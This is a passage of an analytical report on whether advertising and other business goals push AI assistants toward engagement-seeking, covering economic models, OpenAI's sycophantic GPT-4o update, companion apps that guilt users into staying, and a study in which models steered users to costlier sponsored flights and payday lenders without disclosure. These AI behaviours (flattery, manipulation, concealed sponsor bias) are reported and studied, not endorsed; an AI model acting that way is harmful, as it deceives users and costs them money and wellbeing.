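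So ad-free assistants also have a reward for engagement, contrary to the fourth premise of the case against ads. The funding models differ in who pays for longer use. Under a usage fee, a customer who carries on longer than necessary pays more. Under a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra computing. With ads, the provider also pays for the computing, but ad revenue may more than cover it, and the user gives up only time.

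### A model of addictive services

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) study companies that can make a service worse in order to get people to spend more time on it. Increasing what they call "addictiveness" makes the service less worthwhile overall but makes each additional minute more tempting. It does not lock users in, because people in the model can always refuse to join.

An assistant that gave half an answer and offered the rest on request would fit this description. Its first answer would be less useful than a full one, but the user would gain more by sending another message.

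Each company earns revenue in proportion to the time people spend on its service. In one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples, a user who joins a single service gets

benefit = 1 − e^(−(a − d)) − 0.5a,

where a is the time spent, d is the service's addictiveness, and 0.5a is what the user gives up by not doing something else. Their formulas give the following results, in arbitrary units.

| Market | Addictiveness | Total time spent | User's benefit |
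|---|---|---|---|
| One service, ample time, no addictive features | 0 | 0.69 | 0.153 |
| One ad-funded service, ample time | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One ad-funded service, time limited to 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.144 |
| Two ad-funded services, time limited to 0.5 | 0.05 each | 0.50 | 0.112 |

When people have plenty of time, a monopoly makes its service so addictive that use rises by 44% and the user gains nothing from joining. Competition can help in that case because users could switch to another service.

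Competition harms users when they have little time to spare. A single company already gets all the time its user has, so it gains nothing from making the service worse. Two companies split that time, and each uses addictive features to take some of the other's share. Total use stays the same, but the user's benefit falls by 22%. The benefit would have been 0.192 with two services and no addictive features.

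Ichihashi and Kim then let the companies charge a fixed fee instead of earning money from attention. Every company removes its addictive features, because longer use no longer brings in revenue. But users are not always better off, since they now have to pay. If the two services compete for the same limited time, and users give up nothing else by spending it, the user's benefit is 0.345 with fees and 0.362 when the companies earn money from attention. Addictive features increase what users gain by moving time from one service to the other. Users can therefore threaten more credibly to drop one service, and each company has to offer them more to keep them.

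The model supports the view that earning money from attention can lower quality, but it does not fit assistants perfectly. In the model, extra use costs companies nothing, whereas an assistant's computing costs reduce or eliminate the gain from longer use. The model also assumes that people pay a single fee, knowing what they will get. A monthly subscription must be renewed, which brings back some of the incentive to build habits.

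Ichihashi and Kim also assume that people recognise addictive services before joining and can avoid them. They say the model suits users who are susceptible to addictive features but aware of the problem. If users could not tell that an assistant was stretching out its answers, the provider would have less reason not to do it. However, they find that competing services have no addictive features if each person can join only one. An assistant that remembers years of conversations may come closer to that case than social media does, because using two assistants means dividing one's history between them.

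### Anthropic's case for staying ad-free

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant would not carry ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads outside the answer would give the company a reason to increase how long people use the assistant and how often they return. It adds that "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one".

The company gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while the provider of an ad-supported one would also have to consider whether the conversation offered a chance to sell something. This argument is stronger than the one about time because it applies directly when advertisers pay by click or by sale. The argument about time applies when they pay by view, and only if ads are frequent enough or computing is cheap enough for an extra message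 to earn more than it costs.

Anthropic's third argument is that advertising incentives tend to expand as a company builds them into its revenue targets. Anthropic cites the history of ad-supported products but names none and presents no data. ChatGPT's first ten months of advertising partly fit the prediction, since OpenAI moved from a small box below the answer to larger ads that appear while users wait for an image. This change shows that advertising takes up more of the product, but not that OpenAI is trying to lengthen conversations.

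Anthropic was also promoting its own product when it ran a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (Forrester, *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). The company's claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" goes too far, because the subscriptions and business contracts that fund Anthropic also create incentives.

Users can easily see whether Claude shows labelled ads, but not whether Anthropic tries to increase engagement for other reasons. Anthropic's statement includes no specific promise about how the company measures use. Anthropic also allowed that it might need to revisit the policy, and said it would be open about its reasons if it did.

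### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned the day ChatGPT's ad test began. Her essay in *The New York Times* was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

In the full essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, Hitzig does not object to advertising itself. She accepts that AI is expensive and that ads can keep it available to people who cannot pay. She expects OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but worries that later versions will not, because the company is building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. She compares OpenAI with Facebook, which promised users control over their data and votes on policy, then gradually abandoned those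 commitments under pressure from advertising.

The comparison is a useful warning, but it is one case, and Facebook's costs and ad prices differed from ChatGPT's. Facebook could show people more posts at little extra cost, while every ChatGPT reply costs OpenAI money. Most of OpenAI's advertisers also now choose to bid on clicks or outcomes.

Hitzig's most specific claim is that OpenAI reportedly optimised for daily active users before it introduced ads, probably by making the model more flattering. She relies on outside reporting rather than her own observations. If the claim is true, it weakens the case that advertising is the main cause, because OpenAI was pursuing engagement when it had no ad revenue. Advertising could still make the problem worse by giving the company another reason to value each returning user.

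Her commercial interest is less obvious than either company's, since she had no rival assistant to promote and gave up her job. But she did have policies to advocate. She suggests funding free access with a surcharge on businesses that use AI to do work people once did, giving an independent board binding power over the use of conversations in advertising, or having a trust or cooperative control users' data. Only the surcharge would replace advertising revenue. The other two would leave the incentive in place and limit how the company could act on it.

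### OpenAI's promise about time spent

Before the test began, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company added that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI's promise covers only time spent, which is one measure of engagement. The company could keep that promise while trying to increase the number of days people return, the ads they see or the products they buy. Five months before announcing ads, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It said it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

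Return visits are a better sign of usefulness than long sessions because people often come back to things that helped them, though they also come back to things they find hard to resist. OpenAI argued that its goals are linked with users' because people who get real help will want to subscribe. That argument is weaker for people who will never subscribe, and only about 5% of users were paying in spring 2026, according to The Next Web. Advertising is the main way for OpenAI to earn money from the rest.

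There is some reason to believe OpenAI's promise not to maximise time spent, because the company can keep it without giving up much revenue. By the calculations above, the average extra message still loses money, and advertisers who pay by click or outcome pay little for aimless conversation. But the promise also protects users less than it seems to, since OpenAI may have little reason to maximise time spent at present. That could change if computing became much cheaper or if ads appeared after most replies.

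Outsiders cannot check the promise directly because they cannot see which measures OpenAI uses when it trains a model, tests a new feature or sets targets for staff. Advertisers know little more than users do. Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026) explains that OpenAI's system writes its own search queries to match ads with conversations, and that advertisers cannot see those queries. Hiding the queries protects users' privacy, but it also prevents advertisers from telling outsiders which kinds of conversation bring in the most money.

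Researchers can still study what appears on users' screens. *WIRED* asked ChatGPT questions and counted the ads, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined on a large scale who sees them. Such studies can show how often ads appear and to whom, but not whether OpenAI designed an answer to prompt another message.

Kaiser and Schulze came closer to measuring a change in the product itself. They followed 1,898 online shops while OpenAI introduced ads country by country, with the European Union, which did not yet have ads, as the comparison. Unpaid visits from ChatGPT to the shops fell by an estimated 6% to 8% when ads arrived, while the visitors who still came bought at the same rate as before. People may have clicked ads instead of ordinary links, asked fewer shopping questions, or stayed in ChatGPT instead of leaving for a shop. The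 shops' records start only when someone reaches their sites, so they can't show which explanation is right. A similar comparison of ChatGPT session lengths could show whether use grew after ads arrived, but OpenAI has not published that data.

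## Engagement-seeking behaviour in assistants, with and without advertising

In April 2025, more than nine months before ChatGPT carried ads, OpenAI released a version of it that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. People who tried that version before release had liked it and returned to it more often. Engagement-seeking behaviour can therefore arise without advertising, and most of the evidence about it comes from products that made money in other ways. The added effect of advertising is much less certain.

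### When longer use is bad for the user

People often do things they later regret. A company that treats use as proof of satisfaction can therefore make its product worse while trying to improve it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take them away.

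Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. "System 2" is the thoughtful self, whose preferences count as the user's real interests. "System 1" is the impulsive self. If an item appeals to system 1, the user carries on without considering whether to stop. System 2 decides whether to continue only when system 1 loses interest.

The user's expected benefit from a session is

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

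and the expected length of the session is

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Here v is the average value of an item, such as a post or video, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q, and the item triggers the impulse to continue with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The first part of each formula covers the time the user wants to spend. The second covers the time after they have had enough, when they gain nothing and lose W with every item.

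The table applies these formulas to an assistant, treating each reply as an item. It starts from invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.

| Version of the assistant | Replies per session | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2.5 |
| Useful for longer (q = 0.857) | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.667) | 7 | 0.5 |
| Even more moreish (p = 0.75) | 0 | 0 (the user gives up the assistant) |

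Sessions lengthen to seven replies whether the assistant is made useful for longer or made more moreish, but the user gains seven times as much from the useful version. A company that sees only session length cannot tell the two versions apart. It may also get no warning before users quit, because use keeps rising until the benefit reaches zero.

Some features make users want more and are also valuable to them. Suppose a friendlier tone raises p and also adds 0.8 × p to the value of each reply. The user's benefit is highest, at 3.5, when p is 0.5 and a session lasts six replies. Engagement is highest when p is about 0.86 and a session lasts nearly 11 replies, but by then the benefit has fallen to zero. Some friendliness therefore improves this assistant, but a company that maximised engagement would add far too much.

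Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so their result does not depend on advertising. A charity could make the same mistake if it judged its assistant by session length. But advertising can give a company a reason not to correct the mistake after discovering it.

The model describes feeds, where the next item is already there. A person using an assistant usually has to write another message, which gives them a chance to stop. If a reply ends by offering to turn the advice into a weekly plan, the person only has to type "yes". That offer may be exactly what they need, so counting offers is not enough to show that an assistant is wasting people's time.

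In the model, the thoughtful self decides whether to visit, which supports OpenAI's view that return visits are a better sign of usefulness than time spent. But a person returns whether the expected benefit is 0.5 or 3.5, so return visits don't show how large the benefit is. The model also assumes that people estimate that benefit correctly.

### Cases that are hard to judge

Someone who lives alone might talk to an assistant for two hours every evening and be glad of it the next morning. If they would still endorse these long conversations after thinking carefully about them, the conversations are in their interests.

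The model holds W, the value of doing something else, fixed, but W can change. If conversations with the assistant replace calls to friends, the friendships may fade and an evening without the assistant becomes emptier. This lowers W, so the formula shows the person gaining more from the assistant even though their life has become worse. Asking whether users are satisfied would miss this, so researchers would also need to ask about friendships and sleep, and to ask again months later.

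For a student doing algebra homework, the more engaging assistant could be the better one. The student wants the answer immediately but, on reflection, also wants to pass the exam. A hint followed by a question takes more messages than a full solution but may teach more. Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out this case because its impulsive self only prolongs a session, whereas the student's impulse is to end it early. The case is also an exception to Anthropic's remark that the most useful interaction might be a short one. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices, cites research in which students who used ChatGPT to investigate socio-scientific issues reasoned less well in their final recommendations than those who used a search engine.

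Flattery is an even harder problem because the user may never notice it. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If a user describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right, a sycophantic assistant takes the user's side regardless of the facts. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants who had interacted with a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its responses more highly and said they were more likely to use it again than those who had interacted with a non-sycophantic model. They were also less willing to repair interpersonal conflicts.

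The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view (p < 0.001 for both). Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrowed people's attention to their own side. They found the effects across a broad population, not only among people who were vulnerable or unfamiliar with AI.

The study measured what people intended to do, not whether they reconciled. A person who was in the right may also have little to repair. Even so, the results are a problem for any company that relies on its users' reactions. Users gave higher ratings to the model that left them less willing to end a quarrel, trusted it more and were more inclined to return to it. Return visits are not a sound measure of the advice here because flattered users overestimate how good it was.

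### How a business goal can change an assistant's replies

A model can encourage people to keep talking without being instructed to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT, and a business goal can affect the result of that process in two ways.

One is training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

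The weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher overall. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.60 for user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.80 and 0.95.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply's total | Flattering reply's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.870 | 0.815 |
| 20% | 0.840 | 0.830 |
| 30% | 0.810 | 0.845 |

The flattering reply scores higher once ratings make up more than about 22% of the total. Training would then make flattery more common, even though accuracy still counted for most of the score.

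A company can also select for engagement when it chooses between finished versions of an assistant. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Suppose engineers make five versions that happen to differ in how warmly they talk and how often they offer to continue. If the company launches the version that brings back the most users, it selects whatever traits brought them back, even if it never trained any version to increase engagement.

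Small effects can accumulate over successive updates, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, in about a year. Advertising could also influence an assistant through updates. If a company counted ad revenue among the results of its A/B tests, it could favour a version that earned more without ever writing an instruction about ads.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

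OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. By the company's own account, the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it explained in a longer account that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, though the company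 had no evidence that it did so in general.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company's launch checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the people in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company also considered return visits when comparing versions of ChatGPT. Engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.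 The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure. This supports Zoë Hitzig's claim that OpenAI pursued daily users before it sold ads.

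OpenAI's account and the newspaper's are compatible. Ratings could have made the model more flattering during training, and return visits could then have favoured it over the other candidates. But the evidence does not show that OpenAI wanted a flattering assistant. Its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, and the incident shows how a company can reward behaviour it has told its staff to avoid.

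Public complaints made OpenAI quickly remove the flattery that was easy to notice, but a milder form remained in the default model. The company went back to a version from March, known as GG, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Altman had described as too sycophantic.

### Later models and the pressure to grow

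Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

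These remaining weaknesses matter for engagement because a good adviser might encourage someone to stop when a conversation runs long or the person feels addicted. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that OpenAI also introduced a warning about overuse in August. The results apply only to GPT-5. OpenAI has released several models since, including GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and they could behave better or worse.

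After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be 1.2 million people.

Some users disliked the change in tone and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson described the company's general aim as "healthy engagement".

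The memo is good evidence that OpenAI wanted more daily use before it had any ad revenue, but weak evidence that the company meant to bring back sycophancy, since faster replies or new features could also attract people. OpenAI also let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly", which gives them some control over how warm it is. But a lonely person who picks the friendliest setting may still be unable to tell whether it is good for them.

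OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, four days after the advertising test began. Users protested, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold (Fortune, 2026). Withdrawing the model that people were most attached to is only weak evidence that advertising had not immediately made attachment the company's priority. OpenAI had announced the retirement in January, before the test began, and put the model's daily users at only 0.1% of the total, or roughly 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, so keeping them would have brought in little ad revenue.

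### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, so the companies that make them have a stronger reason to encourage attachment than the makers of general assistants do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave a companion app.

The researchers used a GPT model to play a human user. After each companion had replied to four messages, they sent it a randomly chosen farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the response. They collected 200 responses from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Two coders then sorted the manipulative responses into six tactics.

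Tactics included implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, asking questions to pressure the user into replying, and ignoring the user's goodbye. These responses are clearer evidence of engagement-seeking than long sessions are, because the user has just said they want to leave. A follow-up question in the middle of a recipe might help the cook, but after a goodbye it mainly delays the user's exit.

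The user in this part of the research was a program, so the results show what the apps wrote, not how people reacted. The behaviour may also have come from the role the model was playing rather than from a business plan. A model that has learned to imitate affection might write a clingy goodbye because lovers in fiction do. Companies would still be responsible if they kept such responses after discovering that they lengthened sessions.

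Replika, another companion app, shows that users can still become dependent on an app that charges them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it began charging people to exchange erotic messages with their companions. Distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. When a company charges directly for intimacy, emotional attachment makes its customers more willing to pay.

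### Heavy use and wellbeing

In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the assistant daily for a month. They had expected its more human-sounding voice mode to matter, but it made no difference, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. According to the Florida Attorney General's complaint, those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on chatbots.

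The complaint presents these results as support for research on chatbot addiction, which goes further than the researchers did. MIT Media Lab describes the link with daily use as a correlation, not a causal effect. Long conversations might make people lonelier, or people who are already lonely might talk for longer. MIT Media Lab also found that people were more likely to be harmed if they became attached easily in relationships or saw the AI as a friend.

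A trial that randomly assigns people to use voice or text can still fail to show the effect of heavy use, because participants who use the assistant more differ in other ways. To measure this effect, researchers could offer a randomly chosen group of regular ChatGPT users money to halve their time with it, then compare their loneliness with that of other regular users after several months. Studies of Facebook have similarly paid people to stop using the site.

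The MIT research also cannot show whether an ad-supported assistant is worse for wellbeing, since none of its participants saw ads in ChatGPT. But heavy users already had the worst outcomes, so advertising might harm them further if it made them spend even longer with the assistant.

### Whether people who pay get different behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI sold subscriptions and had no ad revenue, yet it measured how often people returned, chose a model partly on that basis and set a target for daily users. This is strong evidence against the premise that companies selling paid assistants have no incentive to increase engagement.

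According to the complaint, Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school, discussed mathematics with ChatGPT, which told him that he was making historic discoveries. It also told him that he would need a paid plan to work out his theory fully, and he subscribed immediately. The complaint says the encouragement continued after he paid and lasted for weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversation and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that flattery can sell subscriptions as well as advertised products.

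OpenAI was not purely a subscription business in 2025, though. Most users paid nothing, and investors valued the company partly for its growth. OpenAI had also started work on advertising by December 2025, when Altman paused it. A company that expects to sell ads has a reason to build an audience first, so the October target might partly have reflected ad revenue OpenAI hoped to earn later.

Companies with similar funding can also make different choices. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, while OpenAI's launch checks still didn't include one in April 2025. Neither company showed ads in its assistant at the time, so the difference must have come from something other than advertising, such as their research priorities or the kinds of customer they served.

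The evidence from 2025 proves that engagement-seeking behaviour can occur without advertising, but not that advertising has no effect on it. Suppose competition and subscriptions already cause an assistant to prolong 10% of conversations unnecessarily. Advertising might raise that to 15% or leave it at 10%, and the evidence from before February 2026 would be the same in both cases.

Even if advertising does make an assistant more engagement-seeking, paying for an ad-free plan may not protect users from that behaviour. If free and paid users receive the same model, any change OpenAI makes to it to please advertisers also affects Plus subscribers, even though they don't see the ads.

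### What the 2026 lawsuits allege

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, almost four months after ads began running in the United States. Its attorney general alleges that ChatGPT's responses are designed to prolong conversations and suggest further topics. The complaint's passages on OpenAI's motives mention training data, more expensive subscriptions and a higher market value, but not advertising revenue.

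If Florida is right about those motives, buying an ad-free plan would not remove them, because OpenAI can also train its models on subscribers' conversations.

The complaint offers better evidence that ChatGPT flattered people than that OpenAI designed it to be addictive. It describes sycophancy as a feature built to manipulate users, but OpenAI withdrew the most sycophantic version within days. It also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Since "yes" is often the right answer, for example when a user asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the rate at which ChatGPT agreed with false claims would be more informative.

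Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to build trust, and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of Platformer's reporting. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

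OpenAI responded that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. It also said that it reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. The average is good evidence that typical teenage use is modest, but it doesn't rule out serious overuse by a minority. If 99% of teenagers spent 12 minutes a day and 1% spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

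A group of state attorneys general is conducting a separate investigation into OpenAI. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed the company for documents about its advertising practices, how it maintains user engagement and ChatGPT's sycophantic behaviour, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The documents could show whether staff working on the model had revenue targets, which outsiders cannot learn from ChatGPT's replies.

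### How to isolate the effect of advertising

Comparing today's free ChatGPT users with Plus subscribers would reveal little about whether subscriptions encourage or prevent engagement. People who pay $20 a month probably use ChatGPT for more demanding work, and they have higher message limits. Either difference could affect how long their sessions last.

Seeing an ad may change what a user does next, for example by sending them to a shop, and earning money from ads may change how the company designs the assistant for everyone. A useful comparison has to separate these two effects, because an experiment that detects the first can completely miss the second.

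| Comparison | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Free users randomly given ads or no ads, with the same model and message limit | Whether seeing ads changes session length or return visits | Changes to the model that affect both groups |
| Identical scripted conversations on Free, Go and Plus | Whether plans with ads produce more attempts to prolong a conversation | Changes that also reach Plus |
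| ChatGPT and an ad-free rival, before and after February 2026 | Whether ChatGPT's behaviour changed more than the rival's | Other causes, such as a new model or stronger competition |
| OpenAI's records of how it chose each model | Whether engagement or ad revenue affected the choice | Pressure that staff never wrote down |

Outside researchers could run the scripted conversations by adapting De Freitas and colleagues' method. They would discuss the same subjects on each plan, say goodbye and count the replies that try to prolong the conversation. If 10% of replies on Plus did so, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 20% on the free plan with 200 conversations per plan, the number that De Freitas and colleagues used for each app. They would need nearly 700 per plan to have the same chance of detecting a rate of 15%.

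The comparison with a rival is better suited to changes that affect every ChatGPT user. Researchers could take stored conversations from before and after ads began and count how often replies ended with an offer to continue. If the share rose from 30% to 42% in ChatGPT and from 30% to 38% in an ad-free assistant, the estimated effect of advertising would be the difference between the increases, four percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if both assistants would have changed by the same amount without ads. That is a strong assumption when companies release new models every few months, so researchers would need to compare ChatGPT with several rivals on many dates.

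OpenAI could settle much of the question with its own A/B test results. The most revealing tests would be those in which users, after several weeks, preferred the model that earned less from ads. If OpenAI repeatedly launched the higher-earning model anyway, advertising would be a much more convincing explanation than competition or subscriptions.

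## Whether sponsors change what the assistant recommends

An assistant can harm its user in a short conversation. Suppose someone asks for a flight, and the assistant recommends a $1,350 ticket from an airline that pays the assistant's provider, without mentioning a comparable one for $600. The person books after two messages and is $750 worse off. Engagement measures would miss this because the conversation was so short. To detect a sponsor's influence, researchers have to check whether the assistant would have made the same recommendation without the payment.

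The worry that advertising will bias what users are shown is older than AI assistants. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, wrote that they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards advertisers and away from the needs of consumers" (quoted in Marschall, 2026, *Ads in Chats*). Google began selling search ads two years later. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, similarly argues that ChatGPT now has advertisers as customers as well as users, and that the advertisers have more money.

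Brin and Page described an incentive, which a company may or may not act on. But an assistant gives its provider more room to act on it than a search engine does. A search engine can favour a sponsor by moving the sponsor's link up the page, where users can still compare it with the others. An assistant often names one or two products and explains why they suit the user, who may never learn what the assistant left out.

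### A sponsored flight at twice the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would recommend a worse deal to benefit a sponsor. The study had 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see, named some sponsoring airlines and suggested but did not require that the model give their flights priority.

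The model then had to recommend one of two flights with comparable schedules. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with the same prompts, lists the sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and the other at $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but these ranges imply slightly more than twice. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They picked the sponsors at random each time, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

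Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so almost every time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the alternative, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and did not disclose the sponsorship in 65%.

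In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt instructed the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
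| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. Of these five models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight or the lender, but also the least likely to mention that an airline was a sponsor.

The models were more reliable when they could do the work themselves. When a user asked for a solution to a maths problem and the sponsor was a study service, every model attempted the problem instead of sending the user elsewhere. Some also advertised the service, including Gemini 3 Pro in 39% of responses.

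These results show how models respond when a company tells them to favour sponsors. They do not show that any company gives this instruction, or that a model would favour sponsors without it. Wu and colleagues also tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The large differences between models suggest that companies could reduce the problem through training, though they could also use training to make it worse.

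Telling models to act only in the customer's interest does not reliably reduce sponsored recommendations. When the researchers gave this instruction, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, at rates that often exceeded 90%.

### Who gets the dearer recommendation

Each request contained details, such as the user's job, that suggested whether they were well off. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of apparently wealthy users and 49% of apparently poor ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only two for Claude Opus 4.5. (Gemini 3 Pro also had a large gap, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for its poorer users, 27% in one place and 0% in another.)

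To separate concern for the user from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues ran the test again with stated amounts of wealth and commission. They modelled the chance of a sponsored recommendation as

P = σ(α + β(c − s)/w + γrs).

Here s is the price of the sponsored flight, c is the price of the cheaper one, w is the user's wealth and r is the airline's commission rate. The function σ converts the total into a probability. The baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor is α, while β is the weight the model places on the user's extra cost and γ is the weight it places on the commission.

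A $1,350 ticket costs $750 more than a $600 one. That difference is less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000, but nearly twice everything owned by someone with $400. The company earns $13.50 from a 1% commission on the more expensive ticket and $270 from a 20% commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This is mildly reassuring, although models that already recommended the sponsor nearly every time could hardly recommend it more often when the commission rose.

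The richer user pays $750 more for a similar flight. One could defend this difference in treatment because a rich person loses less from overpaying, but the user did not agree to pay more because of their job. Models also sometimes recommended tickets that users could not afford. On average, they recommended the more expensive flight in 21% of cases when the user had only enough money for the cheaper one, and in 32% of cases when the user could afford neither.

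### What happened when another team repeated the test

Maier and colleagues published their replication in May 2026. It covered ten models with publicly available weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each experiment had 100 trials per model. The share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% to 81%.

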